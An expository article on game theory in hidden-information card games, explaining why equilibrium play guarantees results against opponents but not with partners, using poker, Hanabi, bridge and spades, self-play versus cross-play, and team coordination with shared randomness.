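# Why Playing with a Partner Differs from Playing against an Opponent in Games of Hidden Information

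## The games and the terms needed to compare them

In a card game of hidden information, players must act without seeing some of the cards that decide the result. Most AI research on such games has dealt with two-player poker, where the other player is an opponent. In bridge, spades and Hanabi, a player has a partner who shares the same score but sees different cards. Partners may not freely tell each other what they see, so they have to pass information through their moves, and the rules allow them few moves for doing so.

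A poker player with a good enough strategy can expect not to lose over many hands against any stranger, but there is no equally good guarantee for someone playing with an unknown partner. This section outlines four games and defines the terms needed to explain why.

### The rules of the four games

Heads-up poker is poker for two players. In no-limit Texas hold'em, the version that researchers mostly use, each player receives two private cards. One player puts in a forced bet of 50 chips and the other 100, and a round of betting follows. The dealer then turns up three cards that both players share, then a fourth, then a fifth, with more betting after each step. A player can fold and give up the pot, check (stay in without betting), bet, call the other player's bet, or raise it. If nobody folds, the better five-card hand wins the pot. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues,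 2026) describes the research form of the game, in which both players start every hand with 20,000 chips, so each hand is a separate contest. It is a two-player zero-sum game because one player wins exactly what the other loses.

In heads-up poker, a bet reveals something about the bettor's cards, and only an opponent is there to use that information. Provost and colleagues saw this problem when they played language models against their own poker program. The highest-scoring model, OpenAI's GPT-5.3, reraised an opening raise only when it held one of the very strongest starting hands. An alert opponent could infer this from the reraise and respond accordingly. Good poker players avoid the problem by mixing, which means making the same bet sometimes with a strong hand and sometimes with a weak one.

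Hanabi has no opponent. Two to five players build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, running from 1 up to 5, and the group earns a point for every card on the stacks, up to 25. All players receive the same score, so Hanabi is a common-payoff game. The deck has 50 cards, with three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5 in each colour. Unusually, players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see every hand except their own.

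On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. To give a hint, the player uses one of the group's eight information tokens, names a colour or a rank, and points out every matching card in one teammate's hand. Discarding a card recovers a token. A played card stays on the table if it is the next card in its colour's stack; otherwise the group loses the card and one of its three lives. The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the group loses its third life, or when everyone has had one more turn after the last card is drawn from the deck.

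Under the published rules, a group that loses its third life scores zero, but many researchers instead count the cards already on the stacks. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) calls these two systems strict and partial scoring. The choice matters a good deal when comparing experiments, because a pair that fails with 18 cards on the stacks scores 0 under strict scoring and 18 under partial scoring.

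In *The Hanabi Challenge*, the paper that proposed the game as a test for AI, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) calculate that two players can give at most 29 hints in a game. Of the 50 cards, 25 belong on the stacks and 25 are spare. When the deck runs out, the players still hold ten cards, and at best one card in each hand is still to be played, so at least eight spare cards never earn a usable token and at most 17 do. The players also have the eight tokens they start with and can earn four more by completing stacks (the fifth complete stack ends the game), which brings the total to 29. They have 25 cards to play, each with a colour and a rank. One hint can point at several cards, but Bard and colleagues still conclude that hints taken at face value cannot identify all 25.

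Good players therefore infer more from a hint than its literal content, meaning what it reveals by the rules alone. They also draw inferences from plays and discards, which everyone sees. A teammate who discards an odd card may be sending a message, acting for an ordinary reason, or making a mistake, and *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) treats telling these apart as a large part of the game's difficulty.

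Bridge has both partners and opponents. Four players, North and South against East and West, each pick up 13 cards from an ordinary pack and play them out in 13 tricks. In each trick, everyone plays one card, following the suit of the first card if they can, and the highest card of that suit wins unless someone has played a trump. Before play begins, the players hold an auction. In turn, each player passes or makes a bid, which names a number from one to seven and either a trump suit or no trumps. The number counts tricks beyond six, so a player who bids four spades undertakes to win ten tricks with spades as trumps. Each bid must outrank the one before. Players can double the opponents' bid to raise the stakes, and the opponents can redouble. The last bid becomes the contract after three passes in a row.

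In the pair that won the auction, the player who first named the contract's suit becomes declarer. The opponent to declarer's left leads a card. Declarer's partner then lays their hand face up on the table as the dummy, and declarer plays both hands. The other two players are the defenders. Each can see 26 cards, their own and dummy's, and has to work out which of the others their partner holds and which declarer holds. Declarer's side scores if it wins the number of tricks it undertook to win; otherwise the defenders score.

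Bridge has only 35 possible bids, and each one reduces the number that can follow. A bid is a commitment that may lose the partnership points, and it is also nearly the only way partners can communicate before play begins.

Spades is a simpler relative in which spades are always trumps, there is no dummy, and each player makes exactly one bid, a number of tricks from 0 to 13. The scorer adds the two partners' bids together. *Bidding in Spades* (Cohensius, Meir and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which one partner bids 4 and the other bids 2. The pair loses 60 points if it takes fewer than six tricks. If it takes nine, it gains 63 points, ten for each of the six tricks bid and one for each of the three extras. A pair that collects ten extras over the game loses 100 points, so bidding low also carries a risk.

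A bid of zero, known as nil, is scored separately from the partner's bid. The pair gains 100 points if the nil bidder takes no tricks and loses 100 if the bidder takes any. Besides trying to make their own bid, the partner tries to play over any dangerous high card that the nil bidder cannot get rid of.

Cohensius and colleagues calculate that, for a spades player who sees only their own 13 cards, the other 39 can be distributed in about 8.45 × 10<sup>16</sup> ways. The figure is the same for a bridge player before the auction. A partner's bid in spades is a single number, which is little information by comparison, but Cohensius and colleagues rate it the most useful thing a player can learn from the bidding when deciding whether to risk a nil bid.

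Bridge and spades are both two-team zero-sum games, in which partners share a score and one team gains what the other loses. (In spades this holds for winning the game, which usually means passing 500 points with the higher total. In any one round both pairs can make their bids and add to their scores.)

| Game | Who shares a payoff | Who sees what | Moves that can carry a message |
|---|---|---|---|
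| Heads-up poker | Nobody; one player gains what the other loses | Own two cards and the shared cards | Checks, calls, bets and raises, with only an opponent to read them |
| Hanabi | All players | Every hand except one's own | Hints, plays and discards, with only teammates to read them |
| Bridge | The two partners, against the other pair | Own hand; dummy's too after the first lead | Bids, passes and doubles, then the defenders' cards; both sides read them |
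| Spades | The two partners, against the other pair | Own hand | One bid each, then the cards; both sides read them |

Within a partnership, bridge is a common-payoff game like Hanabi. If East and West played by a fixed rule that everybody knew, North and South would only have to inform each other and choose well together, and they would share every gain and loss. But East and West make their own choices, and they hear the whole auction. North can't use a bid to tell South about North's hearts without telling the opponents too, so a pair may do better to reveal less than it could. Hanabi players ration their hints because tokens are scarce, and they have no opponents listening.

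### Policy, equilibrium, self-play, cross-play and convention

A policy, also called a strategy, is a complete rule for choosing a move from everything a player has seen so far. Picking rock, paper or scissors with a chance of one third each is a policy for that game, but "play carefully" is too vague to be one. A policy for Hanabi has to cover every sequence of hints, plays and discards that might come up. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) writes a policy as π(a | τ), the probability that a player takes action a after the history τ. The history contains only what that player has done and observed, so if two deals look the same to the player, the policy must treat them the same, even if the hidden cards differ. J is the average score that a set of policies earns, so J(A, B) is the average score that policies A and B earn together.

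A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. If both players of rock-paper-scissors choose each move with equal probability, neither can do better by switching. Poker is far too large for anyone to write down an equilibrium by hand, but programs such as GTO Wizard AI, which Provost and colleagues used against the language models, can approximate one. Over 150,000 hands, GTO Wizard AI beat Slumbot, the 2018 champion among poker programs, by 19.4 big blinds per hundred hands (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). Strong professionals typically win around 5 big blinds per hundred hands.

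Common-payoff games also have equilibria, often a great many. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example. Two strangers each choose one of ten identical levers without talking. They earn 1 point if they choose the same lever and nothing otherwise. Both pulling the third lever is an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone earns nothing, and the same is true of every other lever. The rules give no reason to prefer any of the ten, and strangers who pick at random will earn 0.1 points on average.

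Self-play means training or testing an agent with copies of itself. An agent that learns the lever game in self-play will settle on some lever, say the third, and score 1 every time because its copy picks the same one. Cross-play means testing agents from separate training runs together. An agent from a second run may have settled on the seventh lever, in which case it also scores 1 with its own copy but 0 when paired with the first agent.

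To compare the two kinds of test, researchers pair up the agents in a batch and record the scores in a square grid, with J(π<sub>i</sub>, π<sub>j</sub>) in row i and column j. The diagonal contains the self-play scores and the rest of the grid the cross-play scores. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) averages each part and takes the difference. This gap shows how much worse the agents do with unfamiliar partners than with familiar ones, and a large gap means that they rely on arbitrary habits from training. For agents that settle on levers at random, the gap would be 1 minus 0.1, or 0.9. The test is fairly lenient, since the unfamiliar partners still come from the same training method. Hu and colleagues treat it as a first check that takes little effort, because agents that cannot play with others trained the same way are unlikely to manage with people.

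These habits are mostly conventions. A convention is a shared rule that gives a move a meaning beyond its direct effect, where another rule would have worked as well. Two Hanabi players might agree that a hint about a single card means "play it now", but they could have agreed that it means "keep it". Either rule can work if both players follow it, but if they follow different rules, they will soon lose a life. Bard and colleagues observe that a convention also gives meaning to silence, because the partner could have sent the signal and did not.

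*ConventionPlay* (2026) uses "convention" more broadly, for any feature of two agents' joint behaviour that is enough, once known, for them to coordinate. Its example is a common language, English or French. Some conventions may earn much more than others, and an adaptable player can choose among several to suit the partner. A player who cannot adapt depends on meeting a compatible partner. In spades, as Cohensius and colleagues note, the partner may be a program with the same signals or a stranger with whom the player cannot assume any shared convention.

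Self-play can train a safe opponent without training a safe partner. When it converges, it reaches a Nash equilibrium, and it has produced programs that beat the best human players at chess, Go and poker. Hu and colleagues tried it on two-player Hanabi. They trained twelve agents with the same method, the Simplified Action Decoder, and varied only the layout of the neural network and the random seed. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 when playing with copies of themselves, but only 2.52 when paired with one another.

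## What equilibrium play guarantees against an opponent but not with a partner

Unlike the Hanabi agents in the previous section, two poker programs that train separately and reach different equilibria can play each other without either doing worse for having trained apart. This follows from a theorem that John von Neumann proved in 1928 for two-player zero-sum games.

### The minimax theorem

Take a game in which two players choose an action at the same moment, and the second then pays the first an amount that depends on both choices. A matrix A holds all the amounts, with a row for each of the first player's actions and a column for each of the second's. Both players may randomise. If y lists the probabilities with which the first player picks the rows, and x those with which the second picks the columns, the average payment is y<sup>T</sup>Ax, which is every entry of the matrix weighted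 by the chance that the players land on it. The minimax theorem, which von Stengel sets out in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (2022), is then:

max<sub>y</sub> min<sub>x</sub> y<sup>T</sup>Ax = v = min<sub>x</sub> max<sub>y</sub> y<sup>T</sup>Ax

On the left-hand side, the first player reveals her probabilities, and the second player chooses the reply that minimises her expected payoff. She picks the probabilities that make this minimum as large as possible. On the right-hand side, the second player reveals his probabilities first. Revealing first can't be an advantage, so the left side is never larger than the right. Von Neumann proved that the two sides are equal as long as the players may randomise, and their common value v is called the value of the game. A player with the right probabilities can reveal them without lowering her expected payoff, because her opponent learns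 the probabilities but not which action was drawn.

Poker fits this form too, because each complete policy can count as a single action, with its own row or column in the matrix.

An equilibrium policy secures the value of the game against any opponent. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) proves this by contradiction. Suppose that policy P for the first player and policy Q for the second form an equilibrium. Q is the second player's best reply to P, and since the second player gains what the first loses, P earns its minimum against Q. If some other policy had a higher minimum, it would earn more than P against Q, and the first player would gain by switching to it. But neither player can gain by switching away from an equilibrium, so no such policy exists.

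Policies from different equilibria are also interchangeable. Suppose that P′ and Q′ form another equilibrium, and that the first player uses P while the second uses Q′. P earns at least v against every policy, and no policy earns more than v against Q′, so the result is exactly v and neither player could have done better by changing. P and Q′ therefore also form an equilibrium, which means that a player in such a game doesn't need to know which equilibrium the other has in mind.

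### Matching pennies and a matching game for partners

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads (a) or tails (b). The first player wins a point from the second if the choices match and loses a point to the second if they differ. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) uses a partner game with the same two choices, in which both players score 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

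| Choices (first, second) | Matching pennies: first player's score, second player's score | Partners' game: score for both |
|---|---|---|
| a, a | +1, −1 | 1 |
| a, b | −1, +1 | 0 |
| b, a | −1, +1 | 0 |
| b, b | +1, −1 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that the first player chooses a, and q the probability that the second does. In matching pennies the first player's average score is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). If p is 1/2, the first bracket is zero, so the average is 0 whatever the opponent does. The second player can guarantee an average of 0 in the same way, so 0 is the value of the game.

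In the partners' game, the average score is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Both players choosing a is an equilibrium with a score of 1, and so is both choosing b. But if the first player comes from a pair that settled on a, and the second from a pair that settled on b, they score 0. Each is using an equilibrium policy, but each would want to switch after seeing the other's choice.

A player who knows nothing about the partner can guarantee a score of at most 1/2. Always choosing a guarantees nothing, since the partner may choose b. Choosing a with probability p guarantees the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is largest at p = 1/2. Two players who both toss coins are also in equilibrium, because neither can improve on 1/2 while the other is tossing a coin. This equilibrium is safe, but it yields half the score of the others, and a player who sticks to it will score 1/2 even with a partner who always chooses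 a and would be easy to match. The guaranteed score falls as the number of possible conventions rises, to only 1/10 with the ten levers of the previous section.

MacQueen's 2023 thesis, *Guarantees for Self-Play via Polymatrix Decomposability*, uses driving as an example. Drivers keep left in England but not in Canada. A visitor who keeps left in Canada is following an equilibrium policy, but it is the English one. MacQueen concludes that two-player zero-sum games are a rare case in which an equilibrium is good advice as well as a description of how people might play.

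### Why a surprise from a partner is worse

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compares two small games in which an AI program goes left or right and then a person does. In the competitive game, the program goes right, which guarantees it at least 3 points. The person picks the wrong reply, and the program gets 7. In the cooperative game, the program goes left because the best reply there would earn 8 points for both of them. The person again picks the wrong reply, and they get 1, the worst result in the game.

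Both outcomes fit the definition of equilibrium. Write u<sub>1</sub> and u<sub>2</sub> for the two players' average scores. If P and Q are an equilibrium and the second player swaps Q for some other policy Q′, the second player's own score cannot rise:

u<sub>2</sub>(P, Q′) ≤ u<sub>2</sub>(P, Q)

In a two-player zero-sum game, u<sub>1</sub> is −u<sub>2</sub>, so the inequality reverses for the first player, and an opponent who departs from the equilibrium cannot lower the first player's score. In a common-payoff game, u<sub>1</sub> and u<sub>2</sub> are the same, so a partner who departs from the equilibrium cannot raise the first player's score and may lower it by a large amount, since the definition of equilibrium does not limit the loss.

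The partner need not have made a mistake. In the partners' game above, someone who always chooses b is playing well by the standards of their original pair.

The same difference explains why self-play makes an agent hard for opponents to exploit but does not prepare it for new partners. In a two-player zero-sum game, the agent's copy is rewarded for beating it, so training searches for weaknesses in its policy. Once training has found and fixed them all, a new opponent has nothing to exploit. In a common-payoff game, the copy is rewarded for helping and does so in ways that already fit the agent's policy, so the agent gets no practice with partners who would help differently. In Carroll and colleagues' experiments with a version of the cooking game *Overcooked*, self-play agents did far worse with a human proxy than with copies of themselves.

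Mixed teams of people and AI agents have done well in the video games *Dota* and *Capture the Flag*, even though the agents had trained by methods much like self-play. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the agents' individual skill may explain this, with little need for coordination. In some games a strong enough player can win with little help from a teammate, but this is impossible in the partners' game because neither player can score without the other.

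Agents that train together can also come to depend on a history only they share. MacQueen and Wright give an example in which matching on a gives the first player 1 and the second 0, matching on b gives the reverse, and failing to match gives each −1. Suppose the pair learn to match on a half the time and on b the other half by following a common signal, as drivers follow a traffic light. Each then averages 1/2. If they play without the signal, each still chooses a half the time, but they match only by chance, and each player's average drops to −1/4.

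### Exploitability in heads-up poker

Since poker programs only approximate an equilibrium, researchers need to know how far a given policy falls short. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, define exploitability as the value of the game minus what the policy earns, on average, against its worst-case opponent:

exploitability of P = v − min<sub>Q</sub> u<sub>1</sub>(P, Q)

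An exact equilibrium policy has an exploitability of 0. In matching pennies, a player who shows heads 60% of the time has an exploitability of 0.2, because an opponent who always makes the choice that beats heads wins an average of 0.2 per round.

Bowling and colleagues worked on heads-up limit hold'em, a form of two-player poker in which the rules fix the size of each bet and cap the number of raises. It still has 3.19 × 10<sup>14</sup> decision points. They ran a self-play algorithm for 68.5 days on 200 computers, each with 24 processor cores. The resulting policy, Cepheus, has an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

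To decide whether this was small enough, Bowling and colleagues imagined an opponent who knows the perfect reply to Cepheus and plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of around 5 big blinds, so luck can still shift the lifetime average by 1.64 × 5 / √61,320,000, or about 0.001 big blinds a hand. The perfect opponent would therefore still have at least a one in twenty chance of finishing behind. On this basis, they call the game essentially solved.

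A player who secures the value of a game can still lose on average. Bowling and colleagues calculate that the dealer in limit hold'em should win between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand. A perfect player in the other seat should expect to lose the same amount, and breaks even only by taking turns as dealer.

The guarantee is weaker when the policies only approximate an equilibrium. If neither player could gain more than ε by leaving a pair of policies, then neither can do more than ε worse against a new opponent, but ε may be large. Programs for no-limit hold'em, a much bigger game, used to simplify it by treating similar hands as identical or by considering only a few bet sizes. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) tested several of them, including the programs that came second and third in that year's main computer poker competition,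 and found all of them more exploitable than a player who folds every hand. Such a player loses 0.75 big blinds a hand, the average of the two forced bets. The programs that grouped similar hands lost more than 3 big blinds a hand.

Match results are a poor guide to exploitability. Bowling and colleagues played older programs against Cepheus and also calculated how much each would lose to its worst-case opponent. The figures below are in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

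| Program | Loss to Cepheus | Loss to its worst-case opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 22.2 | 235.3 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 18.9 | 440.8 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 8.0 | 106.0 |

Hyperborean 2009 did slightly better than Polaris 2008 against Cepheus but was nearly twice as exploitable. Likewise, GTO Wizard AI's large win over Slumbot shows that it is the stronger program, but does not establish a limit on how much a specially prepared opponent might win from it.

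The table also shows that equilibrium play does not maximise winnings. Cepheus won 22.2 from Polaris, but the best reply to Polaris would have won more than ten times as much. An equilibrium policy does not test for the opponent's weaknesses. In matching pennies, it wins nothing on average, even against someone who shows heads every time.

In poker, an equilibrium policy does better than its guarantee because weak players make bets and calls that lose money to any sound policy. Visitors to a public website played more than 3.5 million hands against Cepheus and lost an average of 169.9 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Bowling and colleagues ranked the regular visitors by their results in half of their hands and measured their losses in the other half, to avoid mistaking luck for skill. Cepheus won 225 thousandths of a big blind per hand from the weakest fifth and 87 from the strongest,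 while professionals commonly aim for 50 against a weaker player.

A player can try to do better by exploiting the opponent's weaknesses, but this means leaving the equilibrium and giving up its protection. A player who misjudges those weaknesses may do worse than with equilibrium play. MacQueen notes that in spades, a search method that modelled its opponents has beaten one designed to find equilibria.

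### Three or more players

With three players, an equilibrium policy may not guarantee even its own expected score. MacQueen and Wright show this with a game they call Offense-Defense, whose players are here named Ann, Ben and Cal. Ann can relax or defend. Ben and Cal can each attack Ann or attack the other. An attack on Ann takes a point from her unless she is defending. If Ben and Cal attack each other, nothing happens, but if one attacks Ann while the other attacks him, the one who attacked Ann loses a point to the other.

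Suppose that Ann relaxes while Ben and Cal attack each other. Everyone scores 0. This is an equilibrium because if Ben attacks Ann instead, he wins a point from her but loses one to Cal, so his score stays at 0. However, Ann then scores −1 and Cal scores 1. If Cal also switches to attacking Ann, she loses 2 points. Ann could have guaranteed herself 0 by defending, but her equilibrium policy was to relax.

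In a two-player zero-sum game, any point Ann lost when her opponent changed policy would go to that opponent, and the definition of equilibrium rules out such a gain. With a third player, the point can go to someone else, so Ben can hurt Ann by changing policy without gaining anything himself. Two opponents can also change policy at once, which the definition does not cover.

Even so, self-play programs have beaten professionals at Texas hold'em with more than two players. MacQueen and Wright wanted to know what allows this. They measure how much player i's policy can lose when the other players change, and call it vulnerability:

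vulnerability = u<sub>i</sub>(s) − min u<sub>i</sub>(s<sub>i</sub>, s′<sub>−i</sub>)

Here s is the set of policies from training, s<sub>i</sub> is player i's own policy, and s′<sub>−i</sub> is whatever the other players might do instead, each acting independently. The baseline is the score in training. Exploitability instead uses the value of the game, which many multiplayer games do not have.

MacQueen and Wright show that vulnerability stays small if the game meets two conditions. First, it must be close to a bundle of separate two-player games, one for each pair of players, in each of which the two scores add up to a constant. Each player uses one policy in all their pair games and adds up the scores. δ is the most that any player's real score can differ from their score in the bundle. Second, when the whole bundle is near equilibrium, each pair game must be too, so that nobody could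 gain more than γ in any one of them by switching policies. Offense-Defense is already a bundle of pair games, so δ is zero. But γ is large, because Ben would gain a full point in his game with Ann if he could ignore Cal.

For n players, the vulnerability is then at most

(n − 1)γ + 2δ

Player i takes part in at most n − 1 pair games. In each one, the other player can take away at most γ, by the same argument as for an approximate equilibrium in poker. The opponents cannot do extra damage by working together, because player i's total is the sum of the separate results. The 2δ allows for the difference between the real game and the bundle, once for the score in training and once for the score against new players. In Offense-Defense, γ is 1 at the equilibrium described above and δ is 0, so the limit is 2 points, which is exactly what Ann can lose. The result covers any self-play method that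 drives regret towards zero, where regret is what a learner has lost by not using the best single policy in hindsight.

Multiplayer Texas hold'em is too large to check, so MacQueen and Wright tested a three-player version of Leduc poker, which has eight cards and two rounds of betting. They trained 900 sets of policies, in 30 batches of 30, and looked only at the part of the game these policies reach. On average δ was 0.009 and γ was 0.004. The resulting limits on losses were about two and a half times the largest losses they saw when they mixed policies from different training runs. These results are good evidence that separately trained poker agents can face one another safely, although they don't cover an opponent who sets out to beat them. MacQueen and Wright conjecture that multiplayer Texas hold'em works the same way.

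MacQueen and Wright also tried a tiny version of Hanabi. One player sees which of two hands the dealer has dealt and sends one of two signals. If the other two players then both name the right hand, everyone scores 1; otherwise everyone scores 0. Some training runs settled on one meaning for the signals and some on the other. When they mixed players from different runs, the vulnerability was about 1, the full score. Their method found a δ of 0.5 and a γ of almost 0, so the formula also gave a limit of about 1. The nearest bundle of constant-sum games gave every player 0.5 whatever they did.

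In a common-payoff game, all the players' scores rise and fall together, while in the bundle they must always add up to the same total. The closest the bundle can come is halfway between the best and worst scores in the real game, so δ is at least half the distance between them. That makes 2δ at least the whole distance, so for partners the formula can never rule out any score, even the worst.

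## What two partners can guarantee against opponents

Bridge partners must coordinate with each other while playing against opponents, and against those opponents they can hope for the kind of guarantee that a poker player has. If the partners trust each other and have agreed on a complete plan beforehand, the score they can guarantee depends on whether they can randomise together or only separately.

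### Separate coins and a shared coin

North and South play as partners against East. All three choose 0 or 1 at the same time. The team scores 1 if North and South match and East chooses the other number. Otherwise it scores 0. East loses the same amount that the team scores. Farina (2021), in *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, analyses the same game with East's labels swapped, so that the team wins when all three players' pennies match.

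A fixed choice is worth nothing to the team against an opponent who knows its plan. If North and South always choose 1, East chooses 1 too. The partners therefore have to randomise. Let x be the probability that North chooses 1 and y the probability that South does, and suppose that each tosses a coin that the other can't see. The team's average score is:

- xy if East chooses 0
- (1 − x)(1 − y) if East chooses 1

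East will pick whichever is smaller. The two numbers multiply to x(1 − x) × y(1 − y). Since x(1 − x) and y(1 − y) are each at most 1/4, the product is at most 1/16. The two numbers therefore can't both exceed 1/4, so the team can't guarantee more than 1/4. It gets exactly 1/4 if both partners toss fair coins.

*Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997) introduced the team-maxmin equilibrium, which gives a team the best result it can guarantee when its members randomise independently. Against a single opponent, it is also the Nash equilibrium with the highest score for the team. Other Nash equilibria can be much worse. If all three players in this game choose 1, the team scores 0, and neither partner can improve the score alone, because a partner who switched to 0 would no longer match the other. North and South would score 1 if they both switched.

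If North and South can both see a single coin toss that East cannot, they can both choose 1 on heads and 0 on tails. The team then scores half the time, whatever East does. No plan can guarantee more, because East can also choose by tossing a coin, and then even a pair that always matches will differ from East only half the time.

| North, South | Chance with separate coins | Chance with a shared coin | When the team scores |
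|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | If East chooses 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1/4 | 0 | Never |
| 1, 0 | 1/4 | 0 | Never |
| 1, 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | If East chooses 0 |

In both cases, each partner viewed alone chooses 1 half the time. The shared coin only prevents the partners from choosing different numbers. It has to stay hidden from East, who could otherwise copy the team's number every time and hold the team to 0.

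The order in which the sides commit themselves also matters, as it does not in a two-player zero-sum game. Suppose that East must announce a probability z of choosing 1 before the partners decide. If they both choose 0 they score z on average, and if they both choose 1 they score 1 − z. They can take the larger of the two, so East does best to announce 1/2, and the team gets 1/2 without any coin at all. For partners who randomise separately, then:

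max<sub>x,y</sub> min<sub>z</sub> u = 1/4, but min<sub>z</sub> max<sub>x,y</sub> u = 1/2

where u is the team's average score. The minimax theorem would make these equal if North and South were one player. It relies on a player's being able to mix any two policies in any proportion. North and South can both choose 0, or both choose 1, but no separate probabilities x and y give them an even chance of each with no mismatches in between. A shared coin does, and with it both sides of the equation become 1/2.

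The gap widens with more choices and more partners. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2018) describes a game in which every partner has to pick the same one of m actions as the opponent. A team with shared private randomness secures 1/m however many partners it has, but when partners randomise separately, two secure only 1/m² and three only 1/m³. With ten actions, two partners therefore secure 1/10 with shared randomness and 1/100 without it. These games are built to make the loss large. In randomly generated games, even teams with no means of coordinating lost very little compared with teams that could communicate throughout.

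### What partners can arrange before the game

Farina imagines a team with shared private randomness preparing a set of envelopes, each containing full instructions for both partners. Just before play, the partners draw one envelope with agreed probabilities and follow it. They do not have to meet to draw it, because they could each feed the time on a common clock into the same random number generator and get the same envelope.

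A plan made before the game can't include what a partner will learn during it. Celli and Gatti illustrate this with a partner they call a spy, who sees the opponent's move but has no move of their own. In the simplest case, the opponent picks 0 or 1, and the spy's partner has to name the number. The team always succeeds if the spy can speak, but only half the time if the partners can only agree on plans beforehand, and a shared coin doesn't help. Private communication during play, which card games forbid, would make a team equivalent to one player who sees everything its members see.

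A shared coin can, however, hide the meaning of a public message. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which chance picks 0 or 1 and shows it only to North. North then announces 0 or 1 aloud. South and East each guess the number, and the team wins only if South is right and East is wrong. If North tells the truth, East is right too and the team never wins. If North's announcement reveals nothing, South and East both have to guess, and the team wins a quarter of the time, which is the best the partners can do without a shared coin.

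With a secret coin flip that only they can see, North and South can agree that North will tell the truth on heads and lie on tails. South knows how the coin fell, so South can always work out the number. East learns nothing, because the announcement is equally likely to be true or false, and guesses wrong half the time. The team's chance of winning therefore doubles from 1/4 to 1/2. Whether bridge players may do something similar depends on the disclosure rules, which a later section covers.

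### Treating a team as one player

In the first game above, a pair with a shared coin is in effect one player whose actions are pairs of numbers. When cards are hidden, however, a single player who made both North's and South's decisions would see North's hand on North's turns but have to forget it on South's turns, since South has never seen it. Game theorists call this imperfect recall. In *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall*, Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2020) describe bridge as a game in which each of the four players can remember everything they have seen and done, but a team considered as one player cannot.

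Harold Kuhn proved in the 1950s that a player who never forgets can do equally well by drawing a complete policy at random before the game or by randomising afresh at each turn. This isn't true for forgetful players, as the coin game shows. Randomising at each turn is like using separate coins, which guarantees 1/4, while drawing a complete policy beforehand is like using a shared coin, which guarantees 1/2.

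Without opponents, partners don't need either kind of coin. A random plan's average score is an average over fixed plans, and at least one of those fixed plans must do at least as well as the average. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2025) gives an example in which Alice and Bob each choose a side of a coin after somebody rolls a die marked 0, 1 and 2. They win by matching if the number is even and by differing if it is odd. If neither sees the die, they can do no better than always choosing heads, which wins two times in three. The same reasoning applies to Hanabi, where the players know their team's plan and have no opponent to surprise.

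Researchers can turn a team with hidden cards into a single ordinary player by giving that player only the information both partners share, so that it never has to forget one partner's cards when acting for the other. Carminati, Cacciamani and colleagues (2022) call this player a coordinator in *Public Information Representation for Adversarial Team Games*. In bridge, before the opening lead, the coordinator knows only the bidding so far and the partners' plan. A sensible bid by North depends on cards the coordinator hasn't seen, so on North's turn it chooses a prescription, which is a list giving an action for every hand North might hold. North then takes the action listed for the actual hand.

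In a small card game, North holds an ace, a king or a queen and can bet or pass. With two actions for each of three cards, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 prescriptions. One of them is to bet with the ace and pass otherwise. If North bets, the coordinator can conclude that North has the ace, and if North passes, that North has the king or the queen. The coordinator uses this to choose the next prescription, which is for South. The choice of North's prescription therefore determines both what North does with each card and what that action reveals.

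Before the game, the partners jointly draw a complete policy for the coordinator. Each then works out privately what the coordinator would do at every point, so they don't have to send each other prescriptions during play. An opposing pair has its own coordinator. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues prove that the resulting game is equivalent to the original, in that each fixed plan for a team matches exactly one fixed policy for its coordinator and yields the same scores. The coordinators never forget anything, so this is an ordinary two-player zero-sum game. The minimax theorem holds again, and researchers can apply the algorithms they developed for heads-up poker.

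### Why the coordinator's game grows so large

The coordinator has too many prescriptions to choose from. A bridge dealer can hold any of about 635 billion hands and can open the auction with a pass or any of 35 bids. The dealer sees one hand and chooses among these 36 calls, but the coordinator must choose a call for every possible hand. Its first decision therefore has 36 to the power of about 635 billion options, a number with almost a trillion digits.

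Carminati, Zhang and colleagues measured the growth in Kuhn poker, a toy game with one card per player and a single round of betting. Two players formed a team against the third.

| Number of card ranks | Positions in the original game | Positions in the coordinators' game | Links in the compact form, for the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 151 | 2,119 | 918 |
| 4 | 601 | 45,049 | 6,711 |
| 6 | 3,001 | 6,768,601 | 336,944 |
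| 8 | 8,401 | 617,929,873 | 15,564,765 |

The last column shows their main improvement, a compact form of the game. Different sequences of prescriptions often leave the coordinator with the same beliefs about the partners' cards, and the decisions that follow are then the same too. The ordinary game tree repeats those decisions for every sequence, while the compact form stores them once. With 12 ranks, even the compact form was too big for their computer.

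The size of the original game matters less than how much the partners don't know about each other. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues measure this with k, roughly the number of private positions the coordinator must allow for at one point in the game. If no player ever has more than b actions, the compact form has at most (b + 1)<sup>k + 1</sup> links for each position in the original game. For two pairs playing Texas hold'em, k can be as high as 2,652, because each partner might hold any of 1,326 two-card hands. One version of Leduc poker has about 1.3 million positions, but its k is only 4. The compact method solved it to high accuracy in under a minute, while an older method had not finished after six hours.

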